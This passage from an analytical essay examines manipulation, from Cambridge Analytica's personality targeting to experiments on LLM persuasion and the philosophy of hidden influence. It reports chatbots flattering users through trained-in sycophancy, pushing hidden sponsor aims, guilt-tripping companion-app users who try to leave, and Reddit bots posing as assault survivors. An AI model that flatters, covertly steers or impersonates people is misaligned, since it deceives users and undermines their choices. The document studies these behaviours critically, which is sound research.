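A British court fined SCL Elections £18,000 for ignoring an order from the ICO, and Nix accepted a seven-year ban on running companies. In a settlement with the FTC, he and Kogan agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms they had built from it.

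New Mexico refused to join the other states and went to trial. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay it $25 billion (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). Meta had already said it would appeal against the jury's verdict. The judge pointed to 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years (Hendricks, *'No corporation is too powerful'*, 2026). The case also covered what Facebook had said about misinformation and hate speech, so the $25 billion was not for Cambridge Analytica alone.

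Meta argued that the state had never shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. None of these cases required proof that an advertisement had changed a vote. They dealt mainly with what Facebook did with people's data and what it said about its practices, so the sums don't measure how well the advertisements worked.

### Selling make-up to extraverts

The best-known evidence that personality matching works comes from selling products. In 2017 Sandra Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues published three experiments, run on Facebook, that together reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook let advertisers select people by what they had liked but not by personality, so the researchers used likes typical of extraverts or introverts.

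In one experiment, researchers advertised a beauty retailer to women in the UK. The advertisements for extraverts showed lively scenes with slogans such as "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)". Those for introverts were quieter, with slogans such as "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Each audience saw both kinds. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their audience's personality were about 54% more likely to buy something than women who saw the other kind.

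The effect was tiny in absolute terms. The campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. If equal numbers saw matching and mismatching advertisements, about 15 in every 100,000 women bought something after seeing a matching one, compared with about 10 after a mismatching one. Five extra customers per 100,000 may still be worth having if matching advertisements cost no more to show.

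Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. Its system tries to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond. So even within the extraverted audience, the women who saw the lively version may have differed from those who saw the quiet one, which could explain some of the difference in sales. Matz and her colleagues replied that Facebook's system was highly unlikely to explain their results.

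The study's design partly guards against this problem. If Facebook had sent one version to keener shoppers, that version should have done better in both audiences. But a system that learns separately for each audience who responds to each advertisement could still produce the pattern the study found. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened without Facebook's records of why it showed each woman a particular advertisement. Matching may have increased sales, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

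Another of the experiments, which advertised a puzzle game, has a different problem. The researchers showed an introverted audience either the game's standard advertisement, which promised intense action, or a new one that suggested a puzzle to relax with after a hard day. The new one won more customers, but the researchers did not show it to extraverts, who might also have preferred it. It may have worked because it was a better advertisement in general, not because it matched the audience's personality.

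### A good message and a good match

An invented example shows why this difference matters. A campaign has two advertisements and knows how far each moves voters towards its position on a 100-point scale. Half the voters are high in openness and half are low.

| | Voters high in openness | Voters low in openness |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A | 4 points | 3 points |
| Advertisement B | 2 points | 3.5 points |

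The average shift is 3.75 points if every voter sees the matching advertisement and 2.5 points if every voter sees the wrong one. A researcher who compares the two will correctly report that matching makes the advertising 50% more effective. But no sensible campaign would send everyone the wrong advertisement. It could send A to everyone and get 3.5 points without any personality data, so perfect matching adds only a quarter of a point.

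The campaign also has to predict who is high in openness. If its predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with voters' actual openness, it would place about 63% of voters in the correct half. The average shift would then be about 3.3 points, which is worse than sending A to everyone. It could do slightly better by sending B only to voters who were more than 80% likely to be low in openness, but that would be fewer than 3% of voters.

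Matching would be more valuable if real advertisements differed more in whom they appeal to, but evidence from politics suggests that they usually don't differ much. Alexander Coppock and colleagues tested 49 American political advertisements in 59 experiments and found that the average effects were small and varied little between kinds of voter.

In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues reported that choosing messages to suit people's characteristics was, on average, at least 70% more persuasive than alternatives a campaign might use, such as sending everyone the single best message. However, the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they tested. Targeting several characteristics at once worked no better than targeting one, which counts against the idea that thousands of data points reveal a secret way to persuade each voter.

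### Messages written by language models

Cambridge Analytica would have needed people to write a different advertisement for each kind of voter. A language model can do this in seconds. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran four studies with 1,788 participants and found that ChatGPT's personalised messages had more influence than its non-personalised ones. Their evidence came largely from people's ratings of the messages. Simchon and colleagues also relied on ratings, and found that people considered political advertisements more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personality.

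The small advantage that Carrella and colleagues found for matched advertisements supports the same conclusion. But each participant compared advertisements suited to people like them with advertisements suited to the opposite personality. As in the invented example, this comparison exaggerates the benefit of matching.

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts used a stricter test in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), with more than 8,000 participants. For some, GPT-4 wrote a political message of about 200 words using their real characteristics, such as age and political views. For others, it used false characteristics. A third group saw the best message GPT-4 had written without any personal information. The messages changed people's minds, but on average the targeted ones did no better than the untargeted one. Hackenburg and Margetts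 did not target personality traits, so messages matched to personality could still have an advantage.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025. They had a language model argue against people's views and found little evidence that customised arguments were more persuasive than a single generic message.

Personalisation may matter more in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 debated more persuasively when it had personal information about its opponent. But a much larger experiment that year found that personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point.

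Single messages written by recent models are clearly persuasive, but tailoring them to the reader adds little or nothing. People may find the same arguments convincing whatever their personality. Or the models may tailor messages badly, in which case better models could gain more from personal data.

### Is a personality trait a weakness?

Susser and colleagues called Cambridge Analytica's practices manipulative because they were hidden, they targeted individuals, and they were designed to exploit those individuals' vulnerabilities. Voters were unlikely to know that an advertisement had been chosen for their personality, or how. The evidence for exploitation is weaker. Susser and colleagues wrote that the company aimed at voters' inner demons "by its own account", but the phrase about inner demons came from Wylie, who was accusing the company.

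A campaign can fit a message to a trait without exploiting a weakness. Someone high in openness likes new ideas, so a campaign that shows her the most original part of its programme is giving her information she has reason to care about. The picture of the father and child hunting may remind a traditional voter of what he values about guns. But if the campaign picks people who worry easily and shows them a frightening picture of a burglar, with no information about how common burglaries are, it is relying on them to overestimate the danger.

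The 2019 account makes this hard to see because it counts any trait that makes a message work better as a vulnerability. It is more useful to ask whether the message would still work if the voter judged the matter carefully. The original idea probably would, and the burglar message might not. Both are still manipulation on the 2019 account if the campaign deliberately hides why it chose them, because the account doesn't require that manipulation exploit a weakness.

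Politicians have always chosen their arguments to suit their audience. A candidate who talks to farmers about milk prices and to nurses about pay does so openly. The farmers know that she is speaking to them as farmers and can guess what she has left out, and a reporter who attends both meetings can point out that she has promised the same money twice. But a voter who sees the burglar ad does not know that a model has classed her as anxious, and may assume that everyone is seeing the same ad.

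SCL's canvassing software, which AggregateIQ built, falls somewhere in between. Voters expect a canvasser to have a list of names and perhaps a note of how they voted last time, but not a personality score. If she uses one to choose her opening line, the conversation seems more open than it is.

Noggle discusses the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, which was shown to everybody. A small child counts petals just before a nuclear explosion, and a voice hints that Barry Goldwater would start a war. The advertisement's appeal to fear is mostly open, though many writers treat it as a classic case of manipulation. On the 2019 account, it would be much easier to call the advertisement manipulative if a campaign secretly showed it only to the most anxious voters, even if its content stayed the same.

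### Did it work "at some level"?

Susser and colleagues thought it unlikely that Cambridge Analytica had decided the 2016 election, but they wrote that it "seems incontrovertible" that the company's efforts "worked, at some level". Whether the second claim is right depends on what "worked" means.

Some of the advertisements probably changed somebody's mind, but the same could be said of almost any large campaign. Nobody has shown that matching messages to personality changed more minds than ordinary advertising would have. The ICO could not establish which advertisements, if any, drew on Kogan's data. Nix told Kogan that clients had given very positive feedback, but clients' satisfaction is not evidence that voters changed their minds. To measure the effect of matching, the company would have had to withhold it from a random group of voters and compare how they and the other voters voted.

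A small effect could still matter in a close election. If matching had changed one vote in 10,000 among the 30 million people with profiles, it would have changed 3,000 votes across the country, compared with Donald Trump's combined margin of about 78,000 in the three states that decided the 2016 election.

Susser and colleagues judge a practice by its expected effect, so their verdict on this one does not depend on such calculations. In their experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts instructed GPT-4 to use people's characteristics without letting them notice, and to pass as human. Those instructions are very clear evidence of an intention to hide an influence, yet the tailoring made no measurable difference. A campaign that used the same instructions on voters, believing that they would work, would be trying to manipulate them even if it failed.

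## Manipulation by chatbots

A campaign that sends a single message has to guess what will influence each voter, but a chatbot can ask the user questions. Suppose Dana, the owner of the repair shop, asks one whether she should change her invoicing software. It can ask what worries her, and once she mentions tax inspections, which the invoicing company had to infer from her late-night reading, it can bring them up in its next answer. If she objects to the price, it can try another argument.

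Dana will probably also assume the chatbot is on her side, because it is patient, remembers what she said and has no obvious stake in what she buys. If the company behind it has secretly told it to favour one product, the company is exploiting an assumption she had no reason to question. On the 2019 account, this is one way to hide an influence.

### Where a hidden aim can come from

The company that runs a chatbot normally gives it written instructions that users don't see. These can include aims such as keeping people talking or recommending a sponsor's products.

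A chatbot can also acquire something like an aim in training. In a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people which of a model's answers they prefer, then adjust the model to give more answers like those. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the model may learn to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. Ethan Perez, Mrinank Sharma and their colleagues had described the problem by 2023.

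Sycophancy remained a problem in 2025, when OpenAI published an account of it in its GPT-4o model, and Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that sycophantic chatbots made people more dependent on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating users, and that training it to be truthful can backfire by teaching it to deceive more subtly. In March 2026, thirty experts met in Valencia to discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts wanted manipulation and sycophancy to count as breaches, alongside security failures.

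Suppose Dana shows a chatbot a weak plan for a second shop. The chatbot praises it because praise earned high ratings in training, and she may sign a lease as a result. This could happen without anyone at the company intending to mislead her, so her case raises the same difficulty about intention as the blanket shop's software.

### Counting tactics and measuring changed minds

Researchers can measure manipulation by counting what the chatbot does or by measuring what happens to the person. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They define manipulation as influencing people's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason, and they treat it as a kind of persuasion in the broad sense.

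The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant rated a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a 100-point scale before and after learning more about it. Participants could also act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

A third of the participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push one option using manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. Another third talked to the same model, also secretly instructed to push one option, but its instructions did not mention these tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. The rest read a set of cards that favoured one option.

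In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when not. Yet the extra tactics made no significant difference to what people believed or did about the policies. Both versions of the chatbot were more effective than the cards on most measures. They were most effective on investments, where the instructions to manipulate helped on only one of four measures. On supplements, the chatbot without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views that people already leaned towards.

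People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position. This doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, because the chatbot may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting.

The study's main weakness is its comparison group, which read cards that were also one-sided. In the policy experiments, the researchers presented these cards as summaries of top Google results. On the 2019 account, the people who read them were also under a hidden influence. The experiments therefore show how much a conversation adds to a hidden slant, not how people would have changed without the slant. No one talked to a chatbot that openly argued for one side, so the experiments cannot show what hiding the aim contributed. Akbulut and colleagues accept that good arguments may explain some of the changes. The funds and supplements were also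 invented, and results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

### Advice with a hidden incentive

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, stay closer to the 2019 account, using three axes from it to describe manipulation: how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits a vulnerability, and how closely it targets the individual. A case need not score highly on all three. They ask separately whether the influence serves the user.

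The study involved 1,035 people in the US and the UK, who each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated a related statement, for instance that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. The model had a harmful hidden aim, a benign one or none, and in each case it either did or did not have personal details about the participant. Unlike the DeepMind experiments, the study therefore included a group that talked to an ordinary chatbot.

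A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues call this "twice as likely", which overstates the effect. If 30% of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds raises the figure to about 46%.

The researchers also tested four existing methods for detecting manipulative or unethical language. Of the nine scores these methods produced, only a general persuasiveness rating correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and only weakly (0.14). Language models did better when asked to predict each person's new rating directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46.

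The tactics may still have an effect despite the low correlation, because the researchers measured movement in either direction and included conversations without a hidden aim. An honest chatbot can change someone's mind a great deal by clearing up a misunderstanding, and a manipulative one can succeed by keeping someone from changing their mind. People also find manipulation hard to score. Two trained raters judged 17 of the conversations on a five-point scale and gave the same manipulation score in only six, though they agreed better if near misses count.

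Shen and colleagues asked for ratings straight after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted. They also avoided subjects where bad advice could do serious damage. They used mainly one model, but a repeat with 115 people and a Gemini model produced changes of almost the same size.

Both studies suggest that counting a chatbot's tactics is a poor way to measure its effect on people. A company could train its chatbot to avoid using guilt and false urgency without making it any less influential. Susser and colleagues would still object if the chatbot hid its aim.

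### Exposing the tactics as they happen

Some of the same researchers then tested a way to protect people during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. After the third reply, about half of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each suspect reply named the kind of pressure it applied. These participants could click on the reply to see the tactic, how it might affect them and the aim it might serve.

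People without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, while those with it moved 3.3 points. The interface also made them trust the chatbot's intentions much less. Even so, they challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. They argued with its claims about six times as often, and did not resist at all in 40% of their messages.

This fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that showing people a chatbot's instructions halved its effect. In both experiments, people learned what the chatbot was trying to do.

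The interface displayed the tactic and aim that the chatbot wrote down before each reply. A real user would not have this information, because a company that wanted to manipulate its users would not show it to them. When the researchers used software to identify tactics from the text alone, its labels barely agreed with those of two human raters, whose labels agreed only moderately with each other.

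It is also unclear whether the interface made people more discerning or just more suspicious, because nobody used it with an honest chatbot. If people would have dismissed good advice just as readily after a warning, the interface would protect them from manipulation but make the chatbot much less useful.

### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Most earn money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so the companies that run them have a reason to keep people talking. Some users say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a person, so the app can detect when they are about to go.

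*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye met the researchers' criteria for emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Some chatbots acted hurt, demanded an answer or described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies.

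The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds, and those who read a plea that the chatbot existed only for them stayed for 42 seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing". Some of the other replies made people angry, and they wrote back to object. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that people stayed because of enjoyment or guilt. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving.

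These participants were being paid and said goodbye when the researchers told them to, so many may have had no pressing reason to leave. They had also talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Guilt might have a far stronger effect on a lonely person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

A plea not to leave resembles Mike's guilt trip, because the user can see what kind of appeal it is. On the 2019 account, it is manipulation only if the company hides something, for example that it chose the plea to keep people looking at advertisements. A chatbot's promise to say one more thing is more clearly manipulative if it has nothing in particular to say. The test of the apps can't show that the companies planned any of this, since a language model may have picked up such lines from stories. But the result for Flourish suggests that a company can avoid such lines.

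### Recommendations that someone has paid for

Advertising gives companies a more direct reason to hide a chatbot's aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers to choose an ebook from a catalogue of more than 5,000. The researchers secretly picked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and scored how accurately participants could name them.

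| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first in ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Listed first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

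Showing the books in a chat window made little difference to people's choices until the chatbot started to promote the sponsored ones. It rarely lied, but it described sponsored books warmly and at length and gave the others one unenthusiastic sentence or a list of reservations. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot criticized the alternatives. Someone could check every claim it made about a sponsored book and still not learn that it had undersold a better one.

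Hiding the promotion more effectively meant selling fewer sponsored books, though the chatbot that hid it best still sold far more than the search page did. Under the 2019 account, both unlabelled chatbots that promoted books were manipulating people, because the researchers deliberately hid the sponsorship from those people.

The labelled version is harder to classify. Participants knew which books had sponsors and that the chatbot would promote some of them, but they may not have realised that it was also talking down the rest. The labels appeared to fail, but this is uncertain too. The 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant, but the figures are compatible with a drop of about 12 points. The researchers also ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants.

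Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those who had talked to a chatbot that promoted sponsored books were no more willing to do so than the others. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points among people who had talked to that chatbot and by one point among those who had used an ordinary search. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it. People might care much more about being steered towards a loan than towards a $7 novel.

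Users who suspect that a chatbot is favouring a hidden sponsor may be able to protect themselves by asking for a table, though users who trust the chatbot have no reason to ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment in which most of 23 leading models, gently instructed to favour a sponsor, recommended a flight that cost about twice as much. In new tests, a short request for a table cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models, presumably because a table puts the prices side by side.

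None of this shows that the main commercial chatbots take secret payments for their advice. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the large companies' official documents describe clearly labelled advertisements. ChatGPT, for example, may show them below its answers to people on its free and cheaper plans. Users can discount an advertisement in a separate box much more easily than a preference built into the answer.

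### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that, in experiments, AI systems are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's minds. It finds little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread in the real world, or that it works better there than manipulation by people. One reason may be that getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. Outside experiments, people also hear competing views and have more to lose from a bad decision.

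How strong this evidence looks also depends on how manipulation is defined. The report defines it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. Its table of "manipulation capabilities" includes an experiment in which a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, which the report calls arguably beneficial persuasion. If the participants understood what the chatbot was trying to do and it gave them good evidence, Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation. The table is therefore better evidence of how much AI can influence people in general than of how much it can manipulate them.

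Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to collect evidence from real life on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers secretly used AI bots to post more than a thousand comments there. The bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, 404 Media reported. According to Notebookcheck, the bots also had access to each poster's gender, age, location, ethnicity and politics, inferred from earlier posts. iAfrica reported that the researchers falsely told the AI in its instructions that the users had consented.

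According to a draft of the results, the bots' comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often people marked their view as changed. The university later said the results would remain unpublished, which makes it hard to check, for instance, whether the bots and human commenters were answering comparable posts.

The forum's moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" and complained to the university. They also accused the researchers of switching to personalised arguments that the ethics commission had not approved. They pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test its models without experimenting on anyone who had not consented (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "improper and highly unethical" (Ho,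 *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, 2025).

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. But in an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They also said the lack of field experiments left an unacceptable gap in knowledge. They were right about the gap. A downloaded copy of the forum could not have filled it, because it can't show how people respond to an AI they think is a person. But the gap does not explain why the bots needed to pose as a rape victim or a counsellor.

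On the 2019 account, the researchers manipulated the people whose decisions the bots influenced. The forum banned undisclosed AI, and its users reasonably assumed that they were arguing with other people. The researchers deliberately relied on that assumption. The comments did resemble persuasion in one respect, since users had asked for arguments and could weigh the ones they got. How much the secrecy mattered would have varied from comment to comment. An argument about tax rates is equally sound whoever writes it, and a reader can check it. But when a bot wrote as a survivor of sexual assault, the invented experience was part of the evidence, and readers could not weigh it properly without knowing that it had never happened.

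## Why hidden influence may be wrong

Some of the Reddit users who argued with the Zurich researchers' bots may have ended up with better opinions. If the researchers still wronged those users, the reason can't be that the influence left them worse off.

A hypothetical purchase raises the same problem. Priya has a sore back and is looking for a desk chair online. The shop knows nothing about her back, but its records show that she spends more after seeing high prices, so it puts three £900 chairs at the top of her page. The £250 chair below them looks cheap by comparison, and she buys it instead of the £80 chair she would otherwise have chosen. Every description on the page is true. Her back stops hurting, and a year later she is still pleased with the chair. She never learns why the shop arranged the page that way.

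On the 2019 account, the shop manipulated Priya. Philosophers disagree about whether it wronged her, because they disagree about what makes manipulation wrong.

### The autonomy argument

Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices.

1. To choose autonomously, a person must be able to deliberate competently and to endorse her reasons as her own.
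2. Hidden influence damages both abilities.
3. It is wrong to damage someone's autonomy deliberately, unless something more important justifies it.
4. Without such a justification, hidden influence therefore wrongs a person, even if she ends up better off or would have made the same choice anyway.

For the first premise, Susser and colleagues require only that someone who thought about her decision could give a rough account of her reasons and stand by it. They do not expect people to reflect on everything they do or to ignore their emotions.

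Susser and colleagues also reject the idea that people make choices uninfluenced by others. They draw on theories of relational autonomy, which treat people as shaped by their relationships and social circumstances. Priya learned from others how to weigh up a purchase, and her idea of a reasonable price comes partly from friends and advertisements. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that the idea behind autonomy is that "people should make their own lives". Nobody does this alone or from nothing, so people are at most part-authors of their lives. Susser and colleagues think that without some such notion of autonomy, there would be no basis for holding people responsible for what they do.

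If other people shape all of Priya's choices, it is harder to say how the shop's influence differed from the rest. The shop targeted her and profited from doing so, and we can blame it for that. But this does not show that her choice was less her own than one shaped by her upbringing.

The second premise has to show that. Priya does not know that the shop used the £900 chairs to change her sense of what is expensive, so she cannot allow for their effect. This damages her deliberation. If a friend asked why she bought the chair, she would say that it was well made and good value. If she then learned what the shop had done, she would still think the chair was well made, but she might no longer think it was good value.

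The damage is therefore only partial, and Priya can still give a rough account of her reasons. Susser and colleagues set a low standard for autonomy so that ordinary people can meet it, but this also makes it easier for a manipulated person to meet. Their argument works best if autonomy comes in degrees and the shop took away a little of Priya's.

They expect some readers to object that manipulation is harmless when the person would have made the same choice anyway. They reply with a passage by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to furnish his own apartment, pick the pictures and write his own lectures, although a decorator, an art expert or a talented graduate student might do these things better. He wants the results to reflect his own taste and judgement, and feels this even more strongly about his career.

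The passage explains why someone might object to a good result. But Scanlon could hire a decorator without losing autonomy, because he would have decided to leave the furniture to her, whereas Priya never got to decide whether she wanted the shop's help. The passage also suggests that the wrong is more serious when the choice matters more, so it would be less serious for a desk chair than for a career.

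### Can a manipulated person stay autonomous?

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, deny that manipulation always reduces autonomy. They think Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as reducing autonomy by definition, the way a bachelor is unmarried by definition. In their view, whether manipulation reduces autonomy has to be checked, as you have to look at a bottle to find out whether it is plastic.

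Klenk and Hancock imagine an app, Breakthrough, that helps its users free themselves from social expectations. It reminds one user, Cordula, of her goals and prompts her to question them, partly in light of what its algorithm classifies as good reasons. She stops seeing several old friends, trains for a triathlon and fully endorses her new life. Klenk and Hancock think that she is autonomous, but that she also seems manipulated because the app's influence on her is overpowering.

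The example is a weak objection to the 2019 account. Cordula knows what the app is for and uses it for that purpose, so Susser and colleagues can deny that anyone has manipulated her. They would agree that she had been manipulated if a sports company were secretly paying for the app to recommend triathlons, but it would then be much less clear that she was autonomous.

Klenk and Hancock also argue more generally that any reasonable theory of autonomy has to allow for some manipulation in a person's past. If Cordula endorses eating healthily, we can ask how she came to endorse it, then how she came to accept her reasons for endorsing it, and so on. Manipulation could have entered at any stage, so if autonomy required a history entirely free of it, hardly anyone would be autonomous.

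People can recover from manipulation. Suppose a woman's aunt tricked her into her first piano lesson thirty years ago. She may now play entirely by her own choice, but the trick may still have undermined her autonomy on the day of the lesson. Susser and colleagues' argument requires only that it undermined her autonomy that day.

Klenk and Hancock conclude that researchers should test whether online technology reduces autonomy, and suggest studying what makes people feel that it does. But Priya feels fine, so a better test would be to tell people how someone influenced them and ask whether they still stand by their choice. By this test, most of the readers in Salvi and colleagues' ebook experiment had lost little autonomy, since they still wanted their book after learning about the sponsorship. However, people often defend choices they have made, so the test would probably miss some loss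 of autonomy.

### Manipulation that leaves people free to choose

In 2005 the philosopher Sarah Buss argued that manipulation is wrong for reasons that have little to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her first point is that manipulators do not take away people's choices and usually depend on people making them. The shop, for example, needs Priya to compare the chairs and pick one.

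The strength of this objection depends on what "autonomy" means. In *Value of Autonomy*, Darwall distinguishes several kinds. A person has agential autonomy if her behaviour is genuinely her own action, and rational autonomy if she acts on what she believes to be the weightiest reasons. Priya keeps both, so Buss is right about these kinds. But manipulation can interfere with personal autonomy, which means acting on one's most cherished values. Suppose a woman cares most about saving for her daughter's education, and a shop secretly steers her into spending the money on a sofa. She still chooses to buy it, but her choice doesn't reflect what she values most.

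Buss also argues that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless and some is valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate in ways one could fairly call manipulative. Defenders of the autonomy argument can reply that these cases are not wrongful. Patricia Greenspan helps explain why when she suggests that manipulation is wrong if it violates the terms of a relationship, since those terms vary. Two people on a first date both expect some strategy, such as pretending to be less eager than they are, but Priya had no reason to expect the shop to rearrange its page around her spending habits.

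Some manipulation even seems to support autonomy. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. This helps her carry out her own decision. Yet it would have been better if he had helped in another way, which suggests that the manipulation was still wrong in some respect. If so, the wrong cannot simply be that it reduced her autonomy.

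A defender of the autonomy argument could say that Irving did a small wrong for the sake of a larger good, because he reduced Tonya's autonomy for a moment but increased it overall. This is more plausible than saying that he did nothing wrong. It will not satisfy people who think it wrong to reduce someone's autonomy now even to give her more later, but it does explain why Irving should have tried talking to her first. A woman who is leaving a controlling partner also has a special reason to want her decisions to be her own.

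### Harm, use and mistakes

Calo explains more simply what is wrong with companies' hidden influence. In a passage that Susser and colleagues quote, he worries about such influence when it is "coupled with divergent interests", meaning that the company gains from something that may be bad for the customer. Priya came to no harm, so this view doesn't easily explain how the shop wronged her. Calo could still criticise the practice, because the shop would have shown her the £900 chairs even if the £80 chair had been better for her back.

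*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a related argument based on people's welfare. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so outsiders who replace people's choices with their own will often choose badly. The shop didn't know that Priya's back hurt, so it helped her only by luck. The same trick will leave other customers with chairs they can't afford.

According to the encyclopedia, few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does. A nudge that benefits people may still be wrongfully manipulative.

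Other philosophers start from Kant's principle that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason serves them as well as a sound one if it works. In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators leave a person's ability to respond to reasons intact but use it for their own ends. The shop relied on Priya to compare prices sensibly, and arranged them so that doing so would lead her to spend more. On Renzo's view, this wronged her however good the chair was. He says that manipulating a friend for the friend's benefit is also wrong, because "I am still imposing my end on you".

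But an honest shop also relies on its customers' reasoning to make sales. Renzo answers that manipulators turn a person's agency against itself. This is harder to see when the person gets a better chair, though Priya did buy hers partly for a bad reason, that it was cheap next to chairs she would never have considered. Renzo's explanation doesn't really compete with the autonomy argument, since Susser and colleagues accept the Kantian description as another way of making their point.

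Noggle argues that manipulation is bad because it causes mistakes, and mistakes are bad. Priya's mistake was to misjudge what counts as a cheap chair. On Noggle's view, her purchase is therefore only slightly bad, since the mistake led her to a better chair.

Critics doubt that the badness of mistakes can explain why manipulation is wrong. Someone who adds up a bill incorrectly has made a mistake, but nobody has wronged him. Noggle could reply that deliberately causing someone else's mistake is different, but it is unclear whether this captures the sense of violation people often feel when they discover they have been manipulated. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, imagines that Desdemona really was unfaithful to Othello. Othello's belief would then be true, yet he could still complain about how Iago led him to it. Noggle might say that Othello made a mistake in trusting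 Iago's evidence, but Othello's complaint would probably be about Iago, not his own reasoning.

### Is manipulation itself ever the problem?

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation. When it is wrong, the manipulator has infringed some other right the manipulated person has against interference.

In one of Gibert's examples, which is very close to Priya's purchase, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters and ties, so that their high prices make him willing to pay more for the rest. Gibert thinks the saleswoman does nothing wrong. Gibert would presumably say the same about the order of the chairs, unless the shop had infringed a right such as Priya's right to privacy. The wrong would then lie in how the shop used her records, and it would be just as wrong if the shop had used them to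 send her a birthday card instead of to influence her purchase.

However, the customer can see the saleswoman leading him to the suits and probably knows that she wants to sell him as much as possible, while Priya cannot see that other people's pages look different from hers.

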